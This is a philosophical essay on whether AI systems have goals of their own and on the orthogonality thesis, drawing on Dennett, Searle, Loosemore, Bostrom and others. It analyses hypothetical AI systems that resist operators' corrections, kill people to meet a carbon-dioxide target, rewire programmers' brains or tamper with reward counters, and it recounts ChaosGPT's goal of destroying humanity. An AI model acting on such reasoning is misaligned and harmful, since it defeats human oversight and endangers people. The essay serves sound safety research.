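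That second stage has since grown a great deal. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that train models to set goals, plan over long periods and change strategy in uncertain surroundings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that in these methods the model can serve as the part of the agent that chooses actions, and the environment sends back rewards. Models trained this way fit Butlin's description of a learner with goals much better than GPT-3 did.

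Some of what such a model does may not be goal-directed. Butlin says that reinforcement learners become agents gradually, as learning from reward explains more of what they do. The tree-planting agent's fluent English probably comes from pretraining rather than from reward. But if it learned to check a land title before emailing the owner because jobs done that way scored better, that habit is goal-directed in Butlin's sense. On his theory, the goal is whatever the training rewarded, which need not be leasing land, a task the agent was first told about only this week.

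Making goals depend on a system's history raises a serious difficulty. If two chess programs make identical moves, but one was trained by reward and the other was trained to copy the first, Butlin says only the first has a goal. He also accepts that an exact replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not at first be an agent. This may be a reasonable way to use the word "agent", but the two chess programs are equally hard to beat. Likewise, two systems that behave alike in every situation are equally dangerous, whatever their histories. A system's history is still useful evidence about what it will do in unfamiliar situations, where a copy may fail and the original may not.

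### Goals that show in behaviour

The behavioural account starts from what a system does. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed studying any object through the changes it produces in its surroundings and how these relate to the outside events that affect it. Their method deliberately leaves out what the object is made of and how it works inside. A torpedo that steers by the sound of a ship's engines turns when the ship turns, and this is enough to identify the ship as its target. Jonas aimed his complaint about machines and need at this way of thinking.

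The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed a related idea, the *intentional stance*, which means predicting what something will do by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. Tracing the currents in a good chess program's chips isn't a practical way to beat it, but a player can often guess its next move by asking what it would do if it wanted to win. Dennett thought that if such predictions keep working, there is no further fact about whether the program "really" wants to win. He was willing to apply the stance even to a thermostat, though there it adds little to a plain description of the switch.

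Language agents seem very well suited to this treatment. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes the inhabitants of Smallville, a simulated town. Each starts with a written backstory that includes a job, relationships and goals, and the software has them observe events, reflect on them and make plans. An observer who knows an inhabitant's goals and what it has seen can make sense of its behaviour much as they would a person's.

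Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, has a stricter test. By his test, a system wants an outcome "in the behaviourist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. An ordinary blender doesn't want to blend apples. He thinks people might reasonably start to talk about a blender's goals if it removed the oranges someone had put in it, fetched apples and plugged itself in, whatever was going on inside it.

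Soares also argues that the ability to finish long, difficult tasks and the tendency to want things are nearly the same property. The world is too complicated for anyone to plan a week's work in full beforehand, so a system that finishes the work must keep returning to its target after each surprise. For example, an agent that gets 98 per cent of its steps right but never corrects a mistake will complete a hundred-step job without error only about 13 per cent of the time.

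One objection to the behavioural account is that it attributes goals too readily. If a system's goal is the state it ends up in, the system can never fail to reach it, and Barandiaran and Rama point out that the main goal of every living thing would be to die. Soares's test avoids the most serious form of this problem because it depends on how a system responds to obstacles. A dying person usually tries to survive, and if a doctor removes the cause, doesn't look for another way to die.

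A better objection is that a system can produce a plan without wanting the result. A novelist can work out how to poison a duke without wanting to poison anyone. A chess program finds excellent moves, but if someone tips over the board, it does nothing to set the pieces up again. Likewise, a language model that can list the actions that would get the most land leased could equally well list those that would get the least, without preferring either result.

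This is a good reason not to attribute goals to a model merely because it can plan. It is less convincing once software carries out the plans, reports the results and prompts the model for the next step. The model alone may have no goal involving land, but the system made up of the model, its notes and its email account keeps trying to lease land, and Soares's test applies to that system.

A stronger form of the objection is that if the operators can replace "lease land" with "cancel the leases" by typing a new instruction, they control the combined system's goals. Most arguments that AI could threaten human survival are about goals that people cannot change. An agent could persist despite bad weather and unhelpful landowners and still accept correction from its operators, so finishing a week's work does not by itself show that it would resist them.

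The three accounts give these answers when asked whether each system has a goal:

| System | Organismic account | Learning account | Behavioural account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | Only in a minimal sense |
| Bacterium | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Chess program | No | Only if it learned from rewards | Yes, but only on the board |
| Tree-planting agent | No | Partly, through reinforcement learning | Yes, while it keeps working towards the lease |

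The definition of a goal used so far is closest to the behavioural account. That definition does not settle whether anyone should say the agent cares about trees.

### Does a system need organismic goals to be dangerous?

Jaeger argues that algorithms have no goals of their own because they don't make themselves. He therefore considers it extremely unlikely that a general AI will escape human control, and thinks people should worry about harmful uses of narrow AI.

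The conclusion doesn't follow from the claim about goals alone. A torpedo can sink a ship without having goals in the organismic sense. It poses little threat to humanity because it can do only one thing and is easily fooled. To rule out a threat to humanity from other systems without organismic goals, the argument needs the further premise that *only organismic goals can steer behaviour reliably*, meaning that the system keeps heading for a result through surprises that nobody prepared it for.

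Jaeger's best support for this premise is his distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, such as chess, someone has defined every problem in advance. Organisms live in a large world, where information is scarce and often misleading. Before they can solve a problem, they must work out what it is, which means deciding which facts are relevant. A rule for picking out relevant facts would itself have to be based on relevant facts, which would require another rule, and so on without end. A bacterium avoids this regress because it has to stay alive, which makes sugar and poison matter to it. Nothing matters to an algorithm, so Jaeger expects it to fail wherever people haven't defined the problem for it.

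Barandiaran and Almendros offer some practical support. In a chat, a person can ignore a wrong answer and steer the conversation back, but errors build up when nobody is watching. They imagine a baking agent that gets nearly every step right and still puts a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. They found that language-model agents at the time scored far below people on tests of independent work.

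The premise has looked weaker since then. Jaeger's list of things that algorithms can't deal with includes common sense, ambiguity and ill-defined situations. Agents that take a loosely worded request and complete a day's software work deal with all three to some extent. Jaeger could call this mimicry, but a system that mimics steering well enough to get the same result has the same effect on people.

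A system with no needs could plausibly learn what is relevant from human writing. Barandiaran and Almendros observe that a language model can organise words about mothers, mice or forests only by using the traces that people have left in texts. They mean this as a limitation, but those texts record an enormous number of human judgments about what matters in which situation. The tree-planting agent can learn from them that trees grow poorly on land without water, even though it never needs to drink. Developers have also added ways to catch mistakes, such as memory files, step-by-step plans, and prompts that tell the model to review its own work.

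Sceptics can still argue more narrowly that a system may need something at stake to pursue an outcome for decades while people try to prevent it. That is far harder than leasing land for a week with the operators' approval, so no experiment on week-long tasks can rule this argument out. But it is a claim about what machines will be able to do, and the definition of "goal" does not support it.

Several people who accept the organismic account, or something close to it, do not draw Jaeger's reassuring conclusion. Barandiaran and Almendros warn that people who dismiss language models as mere statistics overlook what the models can do, including the risks. Melanie Mitchell, who sees no will to survive in present systems, told Quanta Magazine that systems with access to someone's bank account could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing".

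Di Paolo's comments in the same essay count against the premise more directly. He says a machine that put its own survival first might ask to postpone a job or refuse a trip to Mars as too risky. Its own needs would therefore often interfere with its task. A system without such needs has one less reason to stop, which makes it more dangerous if someone has given it a harmful task.

Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, agrees that present systems pursue only the goals people assign them, but fears machines that become more like organisms. He points out that bacteria and invasive mussels do great damage with little or no intelligence, and that a simple robot that can build its own replacements might do the same. He proposes engineering standards that would stop machines from gathering energy directly from their environment. These could help prevent machines with needs of their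 own, but would not affect an agent running on electricity its operators pay for.

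## Whether a goal given by people can be a system's own terminal goal

Any goal a machine has came from people in one way or another. Many sceptics conclude that the goal is therefore not its own, and that the machine could never turn it against the people who supplied it. The chess program AlphaZero is a simple test case for this argument. Google DeepMind gave it the rules and let it play against itself for a few hours. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, points out that it came to value its queen above its knights, but only as a means, since it will sacrifice the queen if that leads to a win. It pursues the win itself for no further purpose.

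DeepMind presumably had further purposes, such as advancing research and impressing the public, but AlphaZero doesn't pursue them. If the company wanted a particular game to end in a draw, the program would still play to win unless someone changed it.

### Two ways for a goal to derive from people

An inherited goal is *causally derived* from people, because people gave it to the system. It is also *instrumentally derived* if the system pursues it as a means to what people want. AlphaZero's goal of winning is causally derived but not instrumentally derived.

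A goal given by people has become a system's own terminal goal if the system would keep pursuing it after learning that it no longer served anyone's wishes. If a woman who runs her family's bakery would sell it on learning that her parents had never cared about it, her goal of running it is instrumental. If she would go on baking, the goal has become terminal.

Two AI systems could both be told to bring atmospheric carbon dioxide to 280 parts per million and still have different terminal goals. A *deferential* system aims at whatever its operators want and treats the instruction as information about what that is, so it stops if it learns that they have changed their minds. A *literal* system aims only at 280 parts per million. If it learns that the operators have changed their minds, it gains no reason to stop, but it now knows that they may get in its way.

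The sceptical argument works only if AI systems are deferential, meaning that they pursue their goals for the sake of what people want. Otherwise, the fact that people don't want to die out wouldn't restrain them. The usual evidence that they are deferential is that people write the code, choose the training data and type the instructions, but all of that is equally true of a literal system, which pursues the goal as stated whether or not people want the result.

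People can give a system a terminal goal even if it can't learn one. A sceptic might argue that no learned goal is terminal, using an old argument that Petersen traces back to Aristotle and Hume. To learn a goal, a system has to adjust it according to some measure of success, so the learned goal is only a means to satisfying that measure. But the chain of means has to end somewhere, and in a machine it ends in something that people supplied. That could be "do what people want", which would make the system deferential, but it could also be chess wins or parts per million, and then the system's terminal goal isn't about people's wishes.

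The argument is also limited to changes that a system makes by its own standards. Petersen doesn't count it as learning when a cosmic ray or a hammer blow rearranges a brain, but either could change its owner's final goals. Training is far more orderly, but it too changes a network from outside, and the standard it applies need not become the network's own.

### Korsgaard's two distinctions

Moral philosophers have had a similar problem with the word "intrinsic". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) notes that they use it for both the value a thing has "in itself" and the value it has "for its own sake", as if these were the same. Christine Korsgaard separates them in *Two Distinctions in Goodness* (1983). One distinction is whether a thing's value comes from the thing itself or from some other source. The other is whether people value it as an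 end or as a means.

Korsgaard's best-known example of something wanted for its own sake, though its value comes from elsewhere, is a mink coat. Someone who longs for one would not swap it for a plastic parka that kept out the cold better, so she doesn't value the coat only as a means to warmth. Yet the coat has no value apart from the people who wear and admire it.

An example in Langton's *Objective and Unconditioned Value* (2007) fits AI even better. Money is valuable only for what it can buy, but a miser values it for its own sake. Explaining the purpose of money to him would probably not change this, since he may already understand it. The literal system treats its target much as the miser treats money.

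Langton also finds a gap in Korsgaard's scheme. A man called Rudolph values his wedding ring because of his marriage, not for its own sake or for its effects. A machine might likewise carry out an order because it came from the operators, and not because of any good it would do them. This would support the sceptic's argument just as well, because the machine would stop following the order once the operators withdrew it, as Rudolph might stop valuing the ring after a divorce. "Instrumentally derived" should therefore be read broadly enough to include such a case.

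Korsgaard and Langton disagree about whether choosing something can make it good. That disagreement doesn't matter here, because a machine can pursue a goal whether or not the result is good. But their work is useful for separating the source of a goal from whether the system pursues it for its own sake. The claim that AI systems have no intrinsic goals may mean that their goals came from somewhere else, which is true, or that they pursue nothing for its own sake, which needs an argument.

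### Searle on borrowed meaning

One argument, from the philosopher John Searle, concerns *intentionality*, the way one thing can be about another. In the Philosophy Now interview *Minds and Machines*, Daniel Dennett gives the example of a map of Dublin, which is about the city's streets. Many people feel that the map's "aboutness" is derived, because it depends on the people who make and read maps, while a person's thoughts about Dublin have original aboutness, which doesn't depend on anyone else.

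*Minds, Brains and Programs* (Searle, 1980) argues that running a program is never enough to produce original intentionality. Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese and follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. His replies could be as good as a native speaker's, and he would still have no idea what they meant. A computer running the same rules wouldn't understand the replies either. In a later exchange in The New York Review of Books, Searle says that the information in a conscious mind exists whether or not anybody observes it, while the information in books, computers and temperature gauges exists only relative to an observer.

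Others have extended this from meaning to action. *Machine Intentions* describes the sceptic's intuition that a Mars rover's design fixes its purpose completely, so its actions only extend the agency of the engineers who built it. In a 2014 review of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Searle himself concluded that there is no real danger of such machines rising up by themselves to kill people, because they have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency" (quoted in Hibbard 2014, *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*).

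Searle may be right that the man in the room understands nothing, but if the rulebook had him write orders to a factory, the factory would still fill them. "Extending the engineers' agency" also can't mean that a machine always does what its engineers want, since a rover can drive into a crater they wanted it to avoid. Searle's argument is about whether a machine's goals mean anything *to the machine*. Even if they don't, the machine could still pursue them literally and without deferring to people.

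### The two-bitser in Panama

Dennett accepts that the states of simple machines get their meaning from people. His example in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988) is the coin detector in an American soft-drink machine, which he calls a "two-bitser". A US quarter puts the detector into a state, Q, which stands for "this is a quarter". A metal slug of the right kind also puts it into Q, and that counts as a mistake.

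Suppose someone moves the two-bitser to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same weight, thickness, diameter and composition as a US quarter but a different stamp. The detector accepts quarter-balboas, which suits its new owners, and they regard a US quarter as a slug. Nothing inside the device has changed, so only its users' intentions can determine which coin Q stands for.

Moving the device to Panama changes which coins count as mistakes, but it still accepts the same coins. If the new owners want it to reject US quarters, they will have to rebuild the detector. Likewise, the operators' intentions determine whether the carbon dioxide system has made a mistake, but they don't by themselves prevent one.

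### The robot and its sleeping owner

Dennett then describes a much more capable machine. In the version he gives in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), someone wants to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way to get there is to spend more than four hundred years frozen in a capsule. The capsule needs power and protection throughout. The owner could install it at a well-chosen site, but someone might later build a motorway there. It is safer to put the capsule inside a giant robot that can move away from danger and look for energy.

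The owner will be unconscious, so the robot has to make its own plans. It will also meet other robots carrying other sleepers, and some of these will try to exploit it. It has to judge whom to trust and when to form alliances, usually in a hurry and with incomplete information. Its ultimate goal is to preserve its owner until 2401, but it works out its own subsidiary goals, which may involve it in century-long projects. Some of these will be mistakes. Another robot might persuade it to put some other mission above its own, with fatal results for its owner.

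Dennett uses the story to pose a dilemma. If the robot's goals are only borrowed from its owner, however far they have drifted, then human purposes would be borrowed from genes, because natural selection in effect built human bodies as survival machines for genes. Anyone who finds that absurd should accept, as Dennett recommends, that a sufficiently capable artefact can have purposes as real as a person's.

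The robot can fail its owner in two ways, but only one changes its terminal goal. If it spends a century digging a mine that turns out to be useless, it has chosen a bad means, but its goal is still to preserve the sleeper. If another robot persuades it to abandon that mission for a different one, its terminal goal has changed. Dennett says little about how that change would happen. An engineer could reasonably reply that a better robot would store its main goal where persuasion couldn't alter it. The story makes such a change conceivable but not especially likely.

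A goal that serves some people can harm others, even if the goal never changes. A robot that serves one person competes with everyone else for energy and safety. If it is perfectly loyal, it might drain a town's power supply in a hard winter to keep its owner cryonically frozen. Calling a goal "derived from people" therefore doesn't specify which people it serves.

Fred Dretske, who thought that learning turns behaviour into action, took a middle position. He told Dennett that an artefact might acquire original intentionality but could not have it at the moment of its creation. Dennett replied that Dretske was looking for a sharp line in a gradual change, but he agreed that a record of coping with new situations is a good sign of real intentionality. On either view, a goal that people give a system could later become the system's own.

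### Nanay's objection

The comparison between engineers and natural selection is the weakest part of Dennett's dilemma. *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?* (Nanay, 2006) gives two reasons to reject the comparison.

Nanay first asks whether selection explains any individual's traits. Suppose an animal has two young, and one has a useful mutation. That one survives and passes the mutation on to a daughter, while the other dies. The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that mutation and inheritance fully explain why the daughter has the trait. Selection, which here is her uncle's death, made no difference to her. Karen Neander replies that selection repeated over many generations does help explain what organisms are like. Nanay argues only that Dennett needs Neander to be right, and biologists and philosophers haven't settled the matter.

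Nanay then argues that a partial explanation wouldn't be enough anyway. His shirt is white partly because he avoided spilling coffee on it, but nobody would say that its colour *derives* from his care with the coffee. By contrast, if someone designed a corkscrew to open bottles, that is sufficient to explain why opening bottles is its function. In the case of a heart, selection acted on the hearts of its owner's ancestors, so Dennett has to explain what makes all these hearts the same type of thing before he can say that this one has their function.

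He can't say that they share a function, because function is what he is trying to explain. He can't say that they look alike, because a fish's heart is built differently from a bird's, and a malformed heart is still a heart. Shared ancestry doesn't work either, because an eagle's wing and the foreleg of an ancient amphibian share their ancestry but are different types of limb. Nanay concludes that a computer's intentionality is derived in a sense that a person's is not.

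If Nanay is right, people can call machine purposes borrowed without saying the same about their own. But he adds that his argument doesn't show that computers can't think, or even that their intentionality differs from ours. His argument is also about functions, meaning what a thing is *supposed* to do, and he says explicitly that a computer's design doesn't fully explain what it actually does. The sleeper's robot can have the function of protecting its owner and still pursue something else, just as the two-bitser in Panama accepts coins that its new owners would like it to refuse. So Dennett's robot still shows how a machine's behaviour can differ from its purpose, regardless of what natural selection explains.

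### The parallel with contraception

Some human desires are the best-known examples of goals that are causally but not instrumentally derived. Dennett remarks in his *Postscript, 1994* that nobody seriously disputes the biology. The process that shaped human bodies favored genes that led to more copies of themselves. People ended up with a desire for sex, among other things, because for most of history sex led to children.

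Petersen writes in a footnote that nature designed orgasms to reward reproductive behaviour, and that humans have found ways to get the reward without reproducing. Contraception is one of these ways, and people use it knowingly. A biology teacher can explain how selection shaped her desires and still take the pill every morning. The evolutionary function of her desires is a fact about the past, and it gives her no reason to have more children than she wants.

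The parallel has limits. Developers can give explicit instructions, test the result and train the system again, whereas evolution has no foresight and gives no instructions. Another difference follows from Nanay's objection that selection may not be a designer in any strong sense. If so, a couple who use contraception aren't frustrating anybody's plan, while an AI that ignored its makers' intentions would be. People also haven't abandoned reproduction, as a population of billions shows.

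These differences affect how often a machine's goals would differ from its makers' purposes, and they give developers advantages that evolution never had. But the fact that people gave a system a goal still doesn't imply that it pursues the goal for their sake. The biology teacher shows that a mind can understand the process behind its goals without adopting the purpose of that process.

### The argument from the makers' purpose

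The most appealing form of the sceptical argument relies on that rule. It goes like this:

1. A system capable enough to threaten humanity would understand why people made it.
2. It would see that killing people defeats the point.
3. A system that sees that a plan defeats the point of its goal will drop the plan.
4. So it would not kill people.

Loosemore (2014) gives the argument at length in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. The nanny is an AI that people have programmed to maximise human happiness, and it decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's reward system. In a related story, it rewires people to be happiest when they are sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore observes that most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed this, yet the machine in these stories is supposed to be superintelligent.

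Loosemore mainly argues that such a machine would contradict itself. It would know that its reasoning can fail, because its abstract concepts are vague, new information keeps overturning old conclusions, and it has to cut its searches short. In the scenario, the programmers tell it that a design error has led it to a conclusion they never intended, and that the drip is the result. The scenario requires the machine to answer "I don't care". Loosemore calls the assumption behind that answer the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", which means treating a conclusion as final however strong the evidence against it. He thinks an intelligent system would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to remove it. In a longer version of the essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he says slightly more cautiously that the redesigned system would be "(probably) safer".

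Critics answer that the machine would understand its makers perfectly well and still not care, and that this isn't illogical. In a reply to Loosemore, under the heading *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a reader says that the AI could be humble about all its beliefs but wouldn't treat its goal as a belief that might be false. If the nanny AI's goal is to make people's brain chemistry match a certain pattern, the programmers can convince it, correctly, that they never wanted this, but that belief has no bearing on whether the brains match the pattern.

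The critics are right about step 3 in this case. Loosemore's contradiction appears only if the nanny's goal includes the claim "this is what my programmers intended". The programmers' protest is then evidence that the nanny has gone wrong. If the goal doesn't include that claim, the protest is evidence only about the programmers, and the nanny can carry on without contradicting itself, just as a miser can keep hoarding money after learning what it is for.

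A system that came to understand its makers' intentions could rewrite its goal to match them, if it had the skill, but it would use its present goal to decide whether to do so. The literal carbon dioxide system would compare the likely level of the gas with and without the change. It would adopt the operators' real wishes only if doing so served its present goal, for instance by keeping them cooperative. This understanding also tends to come late, because people have to choose the first version's goals before there is a superintelligent system to explain what they should have chosen.

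The two sides also fail to address each other's arguments about safeguards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Loosemore quotes, accepts that it would be an extremely good idea for part of the program to compare the AI's goals with its programmers' stated intentions, but he warns that an AI told to maximise the programmers' *satisfaction* with its code might rewire their brains to make them satisfied. Loosemore finds this baffling, because an AI that is supposed to check with the programmers before it acts should ask them before operating on their brains.

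Loosemore and Yudkowsky have different rules in mind. Yudkowsky is right about the goal "Make the programmers satisfied", since rewiring the programmers' brains is one way to reach it. Loosemore is thinking of a restriction on actions, "Do nothing drastic until the programmers have agreed", which the system would break by rewiring their brains without asking. He is right about that restriction, provided that it really governs the system and the system can't get round it by, say, deciding that surgery isn't drastic.

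### Designs that would make Loosemore right

If a system's terminal goal is to do what its makers intend, then step 3 holds, because a plan that defeats their purpose also defeats the system's own. Petersen discusses a version of this, taken from Bostrom, in which an AI is told to realise the values described in a sealed envelope. Its final goal stays the same, but its beliefs about what is in the envelope improve as it learns about the author. It would have little incentive to harm people in the meantime, because doing so would probably violate the values in the envelope.

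In the mathematical form of this design, the AI considers several possible scoring rules, gives each one a probability of being correct, and rates every outcome by the weighted average:

score of an outcome = sum of (probability of each rule × that rule's score for the outcome)

The carbon dioxide system might have two readings of its instruction, with made-up scores like these:

| Reading of the instruction | Probability | Score for killing everyone | Score for replanting forests |
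|---|---|---|---|
| Only the gas matters | 99% | 100 | 80 |
| The gas matters, but nobody may die | 1% | −1,000,000 | 80 |
| Weighted average | | −9,901 | 80 |

A literal system uses only the top row and prefers killing, by 100 to 80. A system that is unsure what its operators meant strongly prefers the forests, even though it thinks the dangerous reading is almost certainly correct. It would choose killing only if it gave the other reading a probability below about 1 in 50,000. It also has a reason to ask the operators, since their answer would show which reading is correct.

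The result depends on that figure of minus one million, which somebody has to supply or the system has to learn. The system can learn it through *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers what people find rewarding from what they do. Petersen warns that a system which adjusts its goal to fit the evidence will have an incentive to settle on a goal that is easy to meet. He calls this "thinkful wishing" and compares it to deciding that the grapes out of reach were probably sour. A system could also do this by changing the people it learns from until they want whatever it can most easily provide.

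Loosemore proposes "swarm relaxation" systems as an alternative to logic-based machines, which have explicit goal statements. In a swarm relaxation system, many simple elements adjust to one another to satisfy as many weak constraints as possible, so no single badly worded goal can control the system. He thinks the horror stories apply only to logic-based machines. He says nobody has come close to building one with general intelligence, whereas people are swarm relaxation systems that already have it.

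This is a fair criticism of stories in which everything depends on one line of code, and today's neural networks do look more like Loosemore's swarms than his logic machines. A swarm whose constraints included respect for people's wishes would have many reasons to reject the drip. But the constraints have to include that respect, and humans, his seven billion examples of such systems, show that a swarm may not respect the process that produced it. People are flexible, sensitive to context and well aware of their own fallibility, yet they use contraception to avoid the reproduction that evolution selected for.

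Developers could also aim for something less demanding than a system that wants what its makers want. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* proposes building AI systems that follow instructions in safe ways and, as far as possible, have no long-term goals of their own. On this view, the most important motives are those that make a system reject options for going rogue, and developers can get much else wrong without disaster. A system of this kind that controlled carbon dioxide levels might pursue 280 parts per million for its own sake and still be harmless, as long as it kept refusing plans that would kill people.

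## Whether a terminal goal can have any content, including human extinction

The orthogonality thesis holds that a mind clever enough to outwit humanity could still want something as cruel or pointless as human extinction. Developers would therefore have to train a system to refuse plans that kill people. Many people expect intelligence to make this training unnecessary, because they think a mind that clever would not want such a thing.

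### What the thesis claims

Bostrom stated the thesis in 2012. He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, and claims that an agent could exist at more or less any point on it. By "intelligence" he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, not wisdom or kindness.

The words "more or less" cover some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid and could alter itself wouldn't stay intelligent for long. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, also excludes goals so complicated that an agent would need twenty years to check what its goal was. Human extinction is easy to state as a goal and doesn't concern the agent's own intelligence, so it isn't an exception of this kind.

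People read the thesis in three ways:

- *Possible:* a highly intelligent agent with almost any given goal could exist.
- *No harder to build:* a strange goal makes such an agent no more difficult to design than a sensible one.
- *Likely:* knowing that an agent is intelligent tells you almost nothing about its goals, so a strange goal is as likely as a humane one.

These claims differ because two traits can be compatible even when one makes the other unlikely. A jockey could be seven feet tall, for example, but anyone who learns that a man is a jockey can safely assume that he is short.

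Bostrom claims only that such agents are possible. He says in a note that the thesis doesn't imply it would be easy to give a superintelligence any particular goal. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, also defends a version of the thesis that concerns design. It argues that if aliens offered a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason the same way, so it shouldn't need a more complicated mind or a blind spot.

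The claim about likelihood comes largely from the word "orthogonal", which many people take to mean "uncorrelated". Arguments about which minds are possible can't establish that claim. Tarsney concludes more modestly that developers shouldn't be extremely confident, before they deploy a capable agent, that it won't seek power. Showing that such agents are possible is enough to establish that an AI system *can* have a terminal goal that conflicts with human survival.

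### When a person asks for extinction

The simplest way for a system to get such a goal is for someone to give it one. In April 2023 an anonymous user set up ChaosGPT, an agent that ran on the open-source program Auto-GPT and OpenAI's language models, and gave it goals that included destroying humanity. It searched the web for powerful weapons and posted on Twitter, but made no progress toward that goal.

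ChaosGPT had no hatred of people and no drive to dominate them, yet it took steps towards its goal of destroying humanity. It was far too weak to be dangerous, and the goal probably wasn't terminal, since the same software would have pursued a different goal if instructed to. A real case of direct conflict would need a system that pursued human extinction for its own sake.

### Hume on reason and desire

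David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that reason alone never moves anyone to act. A man can work out that it is raining and that an umbrella would keep him dry, but he has no motive to pick one up unless he wants to stay dry. Hume concluded that a man who would rather see the world destroyed than have his finger scratched isn't making a mistake in reasoning. If Hume was right, learning more facts will never by itself give a system a motive to spare humanity.

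Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume's view, which many philosophers reject. Even if some beliefs, such as the belief that killing is wrong, can motivate people without a desire, a strong enough desire could still outweigh them, as a gambler's urge to bet can outweigh his belief that he should go home. An intelligent system might also never form such beliefs, or might work so differently from a human mind that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs and desires.

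### Armstrong's constructive argument

Bostrom's replies assume that certain kinds of mind could exist. Armstrong tries to show how one might be put together. His starting point is an agent that searches for whichever plan scores best on its goal. In the usual mathematical form:

expected score of a plan = sum of (probability of each outcome × score of that outcome)

The probabilities come from what the agent knows about the world, and the scores come from its goal. Suppose the carbon dioxide system is certain what each of three plans would lead to, with made-up figures:

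| Plan | Carbon dioxide (parts per million) | People alive |
|---|---|---|
| Replant forests | 350 | 9 billion |
| Ban all fuel overnight | 320 | 6 billion |
| Kill everyone | 300 | 0 |

The same system, with the same knowledge, can have different terminal goals depending on how it scores plans. If it scores them by how close atmospheric carbon dioxide gets to 280 parts per million, it kills everyone as a means to that goal. If it scores them by how many people are alive, it replants the forests. If someone reverses the second rule, so that fewer people means a higher score, the system kills everyone again, but now extinction is its terminal goal.

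AIXI is the theoretical ideal for this kind of agent, a mathematical design that maximises whatever reward signal someone gives it. No computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines asking a similar agent to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. If the agent would succeed, such a machine is possible. This argument won't persuade someone who already thinks no efficient machine could have the goal, because they will expect even an ideal designer to fail.

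Armstrong has a more practical argument involving an *oracle*, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. Suppose engineers connect an oracle to an ordinary AI that has a terrible goal. The ordinary AI asks what each of its options would lead to and picks the one that serves its goal best. Together they amount to a superintelligence with a terrible goal. An oracle with good values might refuse to answer, but to refute Armstrong, his critics would have to show that nobody could ever build an oracle that answers everyone.

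Armstrong also describes an "anti-agent", whose only goal is to frustrate the plans of another agent. Vengeful people behave a little like this. The goal of an anti-agent directed at all of humanity would conflict with human survival.

He admits that his arguments don't prove the thesis for machines that people could build. One gap is that AIXI maximises a signal it receives, and according to Arbital it would be hard to give such a design goals about the outside world. An agent rewarded when a counter of living people reached zero might tamper with the counter instead. Arbital also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano takes seriously the possibility that only some goals, perhaps those about a system's own inputs, would remain stable in a powerful AI. In that case, such an AI might be unable to keep either human extinction or human welfare as a terminal goal.

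### Would a general intelligence question its goal?

The philosophers Müller and Cannon argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) that people who fear AI use "intelligence" in two senses. When they claim that a superintelligent AI would escape human control, they mean general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. When they claim that intelligence can go with any goal, they mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. Humans have general intelligence, and they sometimes reflect on their goals and change them.

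Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. In the usual stories, the program works out that it can't win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it never works out that some things matter more than winning at Go. They think it is arbitrary to suppose that it could realise the first three things but not the last. An adult playing chess with a small child can step back from the game, see that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

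In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replies that the program could consider whether other things matter more than winning games. But like the literal carbon dioxide system, it would judge by its present goal. If it values only winning, the claim that other things matter more is false by that standard, and intelligent minds are good at rejecting false claims. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximiser couldn't rise above its narrow outlook and decide to preserve ecosystems instead. Häggström answered that an AI that did this would have had a different goal all along, something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal".

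That answer is nearly true by definition. We can use it to describe an AI that changes its mind, but not to predict whether the AIs people build will do so. Häggström himself says that people may not have final goals. A network trained on human writing could turn out to lack them too.

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung distinguishes the ability to reason about morality from the motive to act on the result. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and still have no wish to follow them. Dung also discusses Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to evidence and to moral considerations may depend on each other. If Railton is right, intelligent systems will tend to be moral, which makes a murderous one less likely but not impossible.

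Müller and Cannon accept the thesis for instrumental intelligence, and warn that a highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage if people design or use it badly. They doubt only that such an AI could threaten the whole species without also becoming general enough to question its goals. Armstrong's oracle is a possible counterexample, because the part of the system that understands the world is separate from the part that has the goal.

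### Moral realism

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks about them. If "killing everyone is wrong" is a fact, a superintelligence should be able to discover it, as it can discover facts in physics. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if realism is correct, an AI that was a genuine moral agent would adopt the objective values regardless of what its designers wanted.

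This rules out a terrible goal only if there are moral truths, a superintelligence comes to know them, and knowing them motivates it strongly enough. Häggström examined this combination in an earlier paper, *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018), and judged it and three other challenges "far from conclusive".

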